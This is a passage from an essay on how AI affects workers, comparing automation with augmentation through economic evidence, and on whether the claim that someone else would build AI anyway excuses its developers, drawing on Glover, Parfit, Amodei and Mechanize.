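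Automation lowers labour's share of income because machines take over some tasks, but it also raises output because machines do those tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these the displacement and productivity effects. They also describe a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share again.

Suppose that an economy has ten tasks, that buyers spend the same amount on each, and that people do eight of them.

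| What happens | Tasks people do | Labour's share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 of 10 | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Machines take two tasks and do them slightly more cheaply | 6 of 10 | 60% | 110 | 66 |
| Machines take two tasks and do them far more cheaply | 6 of 10 | 60% | 140 | 84 |
| Machines take two tasks with a small saving, and two new tasks appear that only people can do | 8 of 12 | 67% | 120 | 80 |

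If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, total wages fall from 80 to 66 even though output grows. Output would have to reach 133 to bring wages back to 80. Mediocre automation is therefore a greater threat to workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre automation "so-so" technology, and the self-service checkout is a common example.

They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for American labour by about 0.5% a year and new tasks restored almost exactly as much. Over the next thirty years automation reduced demand by 0.7% a year, while new tasks restored 0.35%. New tasks matter a great deal over long periods. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites research finding that more than six in ten Americans at work in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in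 1940. But the new work does not always go to the people who lost their old jobs. After 1980 automation mostly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional or managerial and required a degree.

New tasks help workers only if people can do them more cheaply than machines can. A power loom could not keep accounts, so it did not threaten clerks' jobs. An AI that could learn any new task as soon as someone thought of it would remove the reinstatement effect. The dispute over AI's direction is largely about how close such a system is.

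### Who gains from better machines

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that better technology raises wages only when it makes workers more useful to employers and when workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. They call the belief that it raises wages automatically the "productivity bandwagon". Their best-known case is the English textile industry. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and for a while created work for weavers, but then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by about two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. The mills hired children and unmarried women at low pay. Wages recovered later in the century, when railways, engineering and offices needed skilled people and workers had begun to unionise and gain the vote.

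This history shows that a generation can go without the gains from a technology. It is weaker evidence that anybody in 1800 could have chosen different machines. Mill owners competed on the price of cloth, so a loom that kept skilled weavers employed would have had to match the power loom's costs.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more concerned with power. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have focused too much on imitating humans. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines that could do every job of his day, such as herding sheep and making pottery. Nobody would have needed to work, but people would still have had no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the value that technology has created since then came from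 doing new things.

The trap Brynjolfsson describes is political, because workers who are necessary to production can demand a share of what it earns. If machines replace them, they lose both their income and the bargaining power they would need to insist on a different arrangement. Brynjolfsson thinks developers, employers and governments all have stronger reasons to pursue automation than its benefits to society justify, though he does not object to automation itself.

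### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and their colleague David Autor have since tried to describe the alternative. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable, and they illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. In the United States, these mechanics earn a median of $79,000 a year and must pass federal exams.

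The first tool monitors the work through a camera on the user's hard hat and gives instructions so clear that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. It would make maintenance cheaper, and airlines would stop paying for expertise they no longer needed. The second analyses a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork, so the mechanic can take on rarer faults. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a job that hardly anyone does yet.

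Only the third is good for every worker involved. The second also lets beginners do work that used to require years of experience, so it could lower the pay of senior mechanics. Many useful tools have this effect. A pulse oximeter, for example, lets a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse.

Some real examples of AI working with people are modest but convincing. Food-delivery riders in China have to telephone customers, which put deaf riders at a disadvantage until one company added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back. Deaf riders then caught up with hearing riders in ratings and overtook them in performance. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, though nobody has data on its effect on their wages.

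Another pair of examples shows that the software itself may do little to determine how AI affects workers. A social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest gives cleaners an AI assistant that explains tasks and checks the results, to help disabled workers become more independent. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technically similar, and they admit that employers might profit more from the cleaners' assistant if they used it the way Amazon uses its app.

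The economist Joshua Gans complains that after reading their paper he still does not know what pro-worker AI is. He has a point, because they acknowledge that most technologies help some workers and hurt others, and nobody can be sure in advance which. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from a free-market think tank, adds that technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that officials in Washington cannot plan. This is a good objection to the government trying to pick the right tools, but a weaker one to removing incentives that already favour the wrong tools, because officials created those incentives too.

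### Taxes, tests and bargaining

American tax law is the clearest example. In *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, which let firms deduct the whole cost of a machine at once. Congress made that deduction permanent in 2025.

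Suppose a worker will do a task for $70 in take-home pay. With a 30% tax, employing her costs the firm $100. Software that does the same task costs $90 before tax and about $95 after it. The firm saves $5 by buying the software, but society spends $90 on something a person would have done for $70. Using a model, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that taxing labor and capital at the best rates would raise employment by about 4%. Many economists want low taxes on capital because high ones discourage investment. But equal tax rates wouldn't require anyone to judge which machines are good for workers, since firms would make the choice.

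Developers also respond to how people measure their work. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and popular benchmarks have a model attempt a task alone and compare the result with a professional's. A design that made a nurse twice as effective would get no credit for it on such a test. Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed in 2025 that researchers also run "centaur evaluations", which score a person and a model working together. These are slower and more expensive because they require recruiting participants.

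Governments could use their purchasing power too. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of school spending. In 2009 Congress introduced payments for hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalties for those that did not, and adoption rose from about 10% to nearly all hospitals in less than a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using public spending in the same way to encourage AI that supports nurses and teachers, for example by paying for care that a nurse practitioner provides with an AI tool. The hospital program shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that the technology will improve the work. Many American doctors complain about the hours they spend on electronic records.

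Workers sometimes bargain over the direction of technology themselves. Hollywood's screenwriters welcomed the word processor, which saved them typing, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened the skill that studios pay them for. Their settlement allows writers to use AI with the studio's consent but forbids studios to require it. Few workers have such leverage. Employers may also automate because workers have it, as McCormick did with his moulding machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A firm can profit from this even if output falls, because its owners keep a larger share of what it earns.

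### A thousand robots in a thousand rooms

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize reject the idea of building AI to work with people instead of replacing them. They accept that AI will assist people for now, because its abilities are still limited, but they believe that systems able to replace workers completely will eventually be far more competitive.

They compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm with building a robot that does the whole job. Even with better tools, a person still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. A manufacturer could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once with no cleaners. They think the same logic applies to nearly every job, and that any country that refused to follow it would quickly fall behind.

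Simple arithmetic supports them. If a person must still do a fraction *h* of the work, a tool that does the rest instantly can speed the job up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A lawyer who must still spend a tenth of the usual time checking documents can become at most ten times as productive. Replacing the lawyer entirely removes this limit and saves her salary.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that automation and assistance need different levels of reliability. Nobody would accept a surgical robot that occasionally failed during a bypass, but a doctor can benefit from a stethoscope that is far from infallible. This is true, but it describes AI at a particular stage. They doubt that AGI is close, and if they are wrong, their reply is much weaker. Their stronger point is that society should prepare for several possible futures, including some without AGI.

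The room-cleaning argument is also incomplete, because it compares only the costs of producing a service and is based on the assumption that buyers care only about the result. That is probably true of a clean hotel room, but some parents will pay for a human teacher even if a machine teaches as well, and a defendant may have a right to a human judge. Such preferences and laws could reserve a good deal of work for people, though not necessarily enough to employ everyone who wanted a job.

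### Does adding a person help?

If people and machines did better together than machines alone, employers would have a reason to keep the people. Chess offered the most hopeful evidence that they could. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult computers. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess the month before, but with computers they drew 3–3. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who used a computer well could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used one badly.

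That advantage lasted perhaps fifteen years. By the late 2010s chess programs were so strong that human advice hardly helped them. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. The outcome is what Barnett and colleagues would predict, though chess is an unusually simple case, with fixed rules and no new tasks for people to move into. Professional players still earn a living because audiences want to watch people.

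Experiments on other kinds of work point the same way. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which used AI older than today's chatbots. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the result depended on which was stronger. Pairs did better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

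Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This is the same pattern as in the earlier analysis, though the technology is different and almost all the studies are new.

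The results behind these averages vary a lot, and only 171 of the 1,955 measurements include the AI working alone. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models that are now out of date. Newer models are stronger, so the results probably overstate the current case for keeping a person in the task. The benefit of assistance can disappear for experts, though the evidence for this is old too. In one trial, 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

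Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This suggests that the worst way to design a tool is to have both do the same task and let the person choose between their answers. It also makes augmentation harder to distinguish from automation, since a good division of labour gives the machine every part it does best.

This question matters in medical diagnosis, where an AI system outperformed physicians in one study. In the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system could ask for more information and order tests, as a doctor would. It found the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, while physicians managed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex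 Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

A physician who reviewed the system's answers might easily make them worse. If the system is right in 83 cases out of 100, and the physician corrects five of its 17 mistakes but overrules ten of its right answers, the number of right answers drops to 78. She helps only if she can tell when the system is wrong, which is hard for someone who would have solved about a third of the cases herself.

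The cases were simulated, and the study compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work, which includes examining patients, noticing what they are reluctant to mention and persuading them to take their pills. In the task model, cheap and accurate diagnosis could increase the demand for these other tasks, just as cheap yarn once increased the demand for weavers. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently. The title of its announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), fits Brynjolfsson's complaint about developers who aim to surpass people.

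### The first jobs to go

The best evidence outside the laboratory on whether AI is replacing people or working with them comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

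Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Claude had sorted the requests by whether the user handed over a task (automation) or got help with it (augmentation). Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly used AI for help. When the researchers analyzed all the measures of AI use together, an increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in young people's employment, while augmentation was associated with a small rise for workers over 40.

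The theory of direction predicts this result, and Brynjolfsson was testing an idea he had championed. He and his co-authors call the results descriptive. The 18-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves when they allow for how many workers in each have degrees, and with all their controls it is no longer clearly different from zero. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

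Even if AI caused the whole gap, the split between automating and helpful uses may not have been anybody's choice. People may hand tasks over to AI in customer service and ask it for advice in management because current models can do the first job but not the second. If so, the helpful uses would become automating ones as the models improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and complements what they learn by experience. If they are right, firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of the experienced workers whom AI helps most, but each firm has a reason to leave the training to other firms.

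### Copying solar power

AI that assists people needs to be competitive, and Drago thinks differential technological development can make it so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this approach in 2002, suggesting that people change the order in which technologies arrive to reduce catastrophic risks. Nothing in physics, for example, requires people to invent a cyberattack before the defence against it. Drago applies the idea to jobs and takes solar power as his model.

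In *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), Max Roser of Our World in Data reports that solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The price fell by about 20% each time the world's installed capacity doubled, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90%. Electricity from a new solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 and $40 in 2019, while the cost of electricity from a new coal plant fell only from $111 to $109. Subsidies paid for many of the early doublings. By the mid-2010s, German electricity customers alone were paying more than €20 billion a year to support renewable energy.

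Drago expects tools for individuals to follow a similar curve. He argues that the makers of these tools will get feedback faster because there are more people than companies, and that automation will create a market because workers will pay for anything that helps them keep up. He would start with models that learn one person's knowledge and act only for that person, which is what his own company is building. He also wants cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and systems that are superhuman in a single field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

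The analogy is weakest on cost. Building solar panels did not make coal cheaper, but the tool that helps an accountant and the agent that replaces her usually run on the same model and chips, so money spent on the tool also helps pay for the agent. Her corrections may also help train the agent, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms already train AI on their own staff's work. A subsidy for assistance could therefore speed up replacement unless it supported something that automation could not use, such as worker training or a legal right for workers to control the records of their own work.

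Time is another difficulty, since solar power took more than forty years to fall from $106 to $0.38 per watt. Drago himself says the incentive to build tools for people is strongest while they still have wages to spend, and that if too many lose their jobs first, augmentation could become too expensive to compete. Governments also paid for solar power because coal smoke and warming harmed nearly everyone, and they would need a comparable reason to pay for AI that employers did not want.

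### What a race rewards

Buyers already lean towards automation. MIT Sloan, the business school where Johnson teaches, describes much corporate use of AI as an attempt to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. Talk of a race strengthens this preference because it encourages buyers to judge success by speed. A health ministry that wants to announce results within a year will prefer a system that reads scans by itself to one that requires two years of training for its radiographers, even if the second would detect more disease. Armed forces face a harder version of this choice, since requiring a commander to approve every target is slower than letting a machine attack without approval.

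Although America's AI Action Plan emphasises dominance, it also promises that AI will improve lives by "complementing" people's work, not replacing it. But officials can count new data centres and exports more easily than they can tell whether AI complements a job. China's "AI Plus" targets measure only how widely people use AI, so a factory that gave its workers AI tools would count the same as one that replaced them with AI.

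Whether the AI race rewards working with people or replacing them depends on how it is won. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology through many industries, the winner will need millions of people who can use AI well, and tools that teach them would be a competitive advantage. If the prize goes to whoever builds superintelligence first, the room-cleaning argument applies most strongly to AI research itself. A laboratory whose scientists must still do a tenth of the work can speed up its research at most tenfold, so a rival that removes its scientists from the process altogether could overtake it, though it would also lose the people who would notice if something had gone wrong.

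## If someone else would build it anyway, are its builders responsible?

An engineer who thinks that machines should not replace accountants may still take a job building one that will. She can say that if she refused, the company would hire somebody else. Companies say that their rivals would build the machine if they didn't, and governments say the same about other governments. All of them draw a moral conclusion about themselves from the claim that the technology is inevitable, but they use two different arguments to do so.

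| | The excuse | The justification |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Somebody will build this technology whatever I do | Somebody will build this technology whatever I do |
| Second premise | So my building it makes no difference | I would build it better than whoever would take my place |
| Conclusion | I do nothing wrong by building it | I ought to build it |

People often use the claim that someone else would build a technology anyway both to excuse building it and to justify building it. These arguments conflict, because the excuse works only if it doesn't matter who builds the technology, and the justification works only if it does. The excuse also needs more support than the certainty that somebody will build the technology eventually, since an engineer's help may bring it forward by a month or make it more dangerous. Both arguments are examples of what Sally Wyatt called the justificatory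 use of determinism, but either may still be sound.

### The weapons scientist

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" is the standard philosophical analysis of this excuse. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Most people would reject this reasoning from a hired killer or a police torturer, though somebody will always take those jobs too. Glover still thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

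Glover began with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one. Each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when a hundred acts together cause a harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. By this principle, if a thousand engineers bring a dangerous AI model forward by a year, each has brought it forward by nearly nine hours.

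The weapons scientist can accept all this, because he argues that the total harm will be the same whether or not he takes the job. The usual retort is "What if everyone did that?", but Glover thought it failed. "That" has to include the scientist's full situation, in which an equally qualified person is waiting to take the job. Asking what would happen if everyone in that situation took the job then tends to give the same answer as asking what would happen if this one scientist did.

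Glover had more hope for an appeal to side effects. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for useful research instead, whereas his replacement might not have done so if the job had been unavailable. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job in order to work as slowly as he can without being fired, and warned that someone who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. People who join an AI company hoping to restrain it from within face a similar danger, unless they are open about their aims.

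Side effects do not always settle the matter. Suppose that the scientist is unknown, has a large family to feed and has almost no chance of other work. Glover thought that the excuse that someone else would do the job could then succeed, and that we should accept this instead of looking for an absolute rule against such jobs. He considered a principle he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me, and objected that a person who follows it may keep clean hands at other people's expense. The philosopher Bernard Williams disagreed that only the total outcome counts. He thought that what a person does is part of who that person is, so it matters who does the harm even when someone will do it anyway.

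Unlike Glover's poor scientist, most AI researchers earn high salaries and can usually find other work. So even by Glover's standards, the fact that someone else would build the technology will seldom excuse them.

### The tenth that remains

Replacements are also rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose an engineer's work adds one in 100,000 to the chance of an accident that would kill a million people. That amounts to ten expected deaths. If her replacement would have added 90% as much risk, nine of those expected deaths would have been there anyway, and her decision to take the job adds one.

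How much the remaining tenth matters depends on the stakes. If the worst possible accident is a website that crashes for an afternoon, it is negligible. But if the accident would kill all eight billion people, the same one-in-100,000 chance means 80,000 deaths on average, and her tenth is 8,000. The same arithmetic reduces the credit she can take for any good the model does. A full calculation would also include the job her replacement gives up, which matters if the replacement would otherwise have worked on making AI safe.

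AI companies treat their best people as hard to replace. Drago cites Meta's offer of $1 billion to a single researcher, who turned it down until the company reportedly raised it to $1.5 billion. Someone offered that much makes a large difference to the project, or at least his employer thinks so. Founders and chief executives have even less excuse to say that someone else would build it anyway, because they decide whether there will be a project.

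### Sixty engineers for fifty jobs

Suppose a project needs fifty engineers and sixty qualified people are willing to work on it. Each of the sixty can truthfully say that the project would go ahead without her, since 59 would remain. But if eleven refused, the project would stop. The outcome that each engineer calls inevitable therefore depends on the choices of the whole group, whose members all reason as she does.

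Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On that view, an engineer cannot excuse her own work by pointing to the other 59 engineers.

It is less clear what an individual engineer should do. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project alone, and the work went on without him. Paul Berg and his colleagues had more success in 1974 because they asked every laboratory to pause at once. An engineer could promise to leave if ten others promised the same, so she would give up her job only if enough people joined her to have an effect. Glover pointed out that such decisions can also encourage more people to make them, which he called a spiral. For example, a small party's rising vote can persuade more people that it is worth supporting. Nobody can tell in advance where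 a spiral will begin, but it needs a limited supply of replacements. If thousands of people in several countries would take the vacant jobs, the claim that someone else would build it anyway is close to true for any group that could realistically organise.

### Better us than them

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. Several of its senior staff later left to found Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful. Founding these companies is easier to defend than the excuse that someone else would build AI anyway, because the founders thought they would make a difference. But each company also added a competitor, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually mean more danger.

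Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest defence of the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He believes the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Because many organisations can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful company can reduce the total risk by improving how all of them behave. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

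The mechanism Amodei describes is mostly competition for staff. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire were attracted by some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence, and competitors can copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

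Amodei admits that this strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and its example reduces this to 15%, but the extra competition brings powerful AI forward by a year. If having a year less to prepare adds two percentage points to the risk, the total is 17% and the company has done good. If it adds six, the total is 21% and the world would have been safer without the company. Nobody knows how much Anthropic's example reduces the risk or how much the lost time adds. Amodei says that Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

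The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the strategy isn't worthwhile. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws its competitors into both races. This might be justified if the industry's best practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also points out that Amodei himself says the method works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what attracts people.

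The hardest point to answer is his suggestion that a company in second place could keep much of the good influence while doing less to speed up the field. Amodei could reply that companies copy winners and that a laggard cannot hire the best researchers, but both are matters of degree, and the evidence for them is Amodei's own experience.

Amodei also thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are too great to give up. Yet he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is hard to reconcile with a defence based only on inevitability, because if others were certain to carry on, a careful company would seem most needed when the danger was greatest. His case therefore also depends on believing that careful developers can make AI safe, and he now wants them to slow down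 together to give themselves time.

### Why recruit people for the inevitable?

Mechanize's essay on the future of AI ends with the question, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago finds this odd, because nobody needs to work for something that is bound to happen. He compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. He also compares them to John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but kept preaching. Drago calls Mechanize's position "technocalvinism" because he thinks it lets people believe they are blameless.

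A Calvinist would answer that God has chosen the means as well as the end, and that sermons are among the means. A Marxist could similarly argue that pamphlets help bring about an inevitable revolution. But this answer doesn't give an engineer an excuse for building full automation. If it is coming because people like her will agree to build it, then whether it comes depends on what they decide.

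Barnett and colleagues have a better defence, which is that the arrival of full automation is fixed but its date is not. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to begin. This is consistent, because people can change when something happens even if they can't prevent it, as doctors do when they delay a patient's death. Barnett and colleagues also argue that sooner is better, because full automation could bring enormous wealth and cures that greatly extend billions of lives.

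The argument for haste can be strong. About 60 million people die each year. If fully automated science could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But suppose waiting a year would give researchers time to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Among the eight billion people now alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the threshold much lower.

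Barnett and colleagues weigh the benefits of full automation against people's wish to keep human work relevant, but they do not discuss the risk of catastrophe. In *You Better Mechanize*, an earlier commentary on the company, Mowshowitz concluded that founding it made sense if, as its founders believed, AGI was relatively far off, the problems would be remarkably easy and faster development would not make them harder. He thinks these beliefs are wrong. If they are, hastening AI could be a serious mistake even though its arrival is certain.

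A company that defends building AI sooner because it would save lives can't also excuse itself by saying that someone else would build it anyway. If it brings full automation forward by a year, it has made a difference, and it is responsible for all the effects of automation in that year, including the wages people lose as well as the lives saved.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the assumption that the choice will always be so narrow. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* agrees that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent at present, but says that it could become one and then choose among technologies. Kulveit offers little evidence that this will happen soon. But the essay's claim covers the whole future of civilisation, so the essay would have to show that humanity will never become such an agent.

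### Who gains from the word "inevitable"

In *Prophets of Inevitability*, a 1998 column for MIT Technology Review, Langdon Winner asked who benefits from such predictions. Forecasters, he wrote, collect lecture fees and book contracts by claiming to know the future, and their audiences get the comfort of thinking that somebody has already written the script. He worried that people who ought to be deciding how to use technology in schools, clinics and workplaces would stop trying. If everyone believes that a trend is inescapable, it probably will be. He cited a *Forbes* article about electronic tracking that warned of Orwell's *1984* and then advised readers to "let the chips fall where they may". Twenty years later, the European Union began enforcing a data protection law with heavy fines. Companies still track people routinely, but under rules that the article's readers had little reason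 to expect.

Since then several writers have applied Winner's question to AI. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits notes that AI companies profit from the technology's adoption and so have an obvious interest in making it look unavoidable. He compares AI to the smartphone, which seemed to be a fact of life until American school districts started banning it from classrooms. The bans show that people can reverse a decision about where to use a technology, but smartphones still exist and the children still have them at home. Eisikovits also concedes that the inevitability argument has force in national security, where a country may be unable to ignore its rivals' weapons, though he fears the argument distracts governments from arms control.

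According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), the technology policy researchers Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue more generally that power over choices about technology shapes the future. They say this power is concentrated among interests that find the appearance of determinism convenient, and they want more public participation in those choices and support for a wider range of technologies. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) similarly call determinism a useful story for the few people who have gained wealth and power through technology, and a trap for everyone else, because it leaves them nothing to do but adapt.

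Convenience cannot explain why critics of the industry, such as Bernie Sanders, use the same language. Technology and Society recounts that he too describes AI as something nobody in particular is in charge of.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in three camps that agree on little else. They compared one text from each: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as bias and exploitation.

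| Text | What its authors expect by default | What they think could change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Governments create an "off switch" and halt development together |
| Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism, which he opposes |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequalities | Communities direct the research, or refuse to build harmful systems |

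Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own solution, and that this crowds out more gradual policies. But they give too little weight to the "unless". A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, and MIRI would hardly ask governments to halt AI if it thought they could not. All three camps believe that people can change the outcome, but only through drastic choices. Three texts also cannot represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

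### Does believing it stop people from acting?

A survey could test Winner's fear that people who think a technology is inevitable will give up trying to influence it. The closest evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 75% thought somebody would develop AI as capable as human experts, and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years. The institute, which published the poll, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

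Even with these expectations, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. The respondents who knew most about what AI can already do were the most likely to expect expert-level AI, at 86%, compared with 59% of those who knew least. They were also more likely to want strict rules. This suggests that believing AI is inevitable does not make people give up on controlling it, though better-informed people differ in many other ways.

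The poll has two limitations. Someone who predicts that companies will build superhuman AI may still think governments could stop them, so the question measured expectation rather than fatalism. Also, telling a pollster that you support a pause takes much less effort than going to a meeting or turning down a job.

Research on what moves people to act has not filled these gaps. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and the risk of human extinction the least. They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and identified two groups that were more likely to take civic action. They compared dangers but did not report whether people thought those dangers were avoidable.

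No published survey appears to have measured both belief that AI is inevitable and willingness to do something about it. Researchers could do so with a simple experiment. They would tell half of their respondents that nobody can stop a particular AI system and the other half that its future is undecided, then count how many letters each group writes when invited to contact a legislator. In a version for engineers, whose refusal would matter most, researchers could ask participants to sign a conditional pledge to refuse certain work.

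## Can rival developers and states cooperate on AI?

An engineer who would refuse to build a dangerous model if ten colleagues refused with her is in much the same position as a company that would slow down if its rivals did. In an assurance game, this willingness makes an agreement possible but is not enough to produce one. The competitors also have to know that the others want restraint, be able to check on each other, be legally allowed to make an agreement, and have nothing to gain by cheating. The agreement also has to cover any competitor who could otherwise take the lead, including those abroad.

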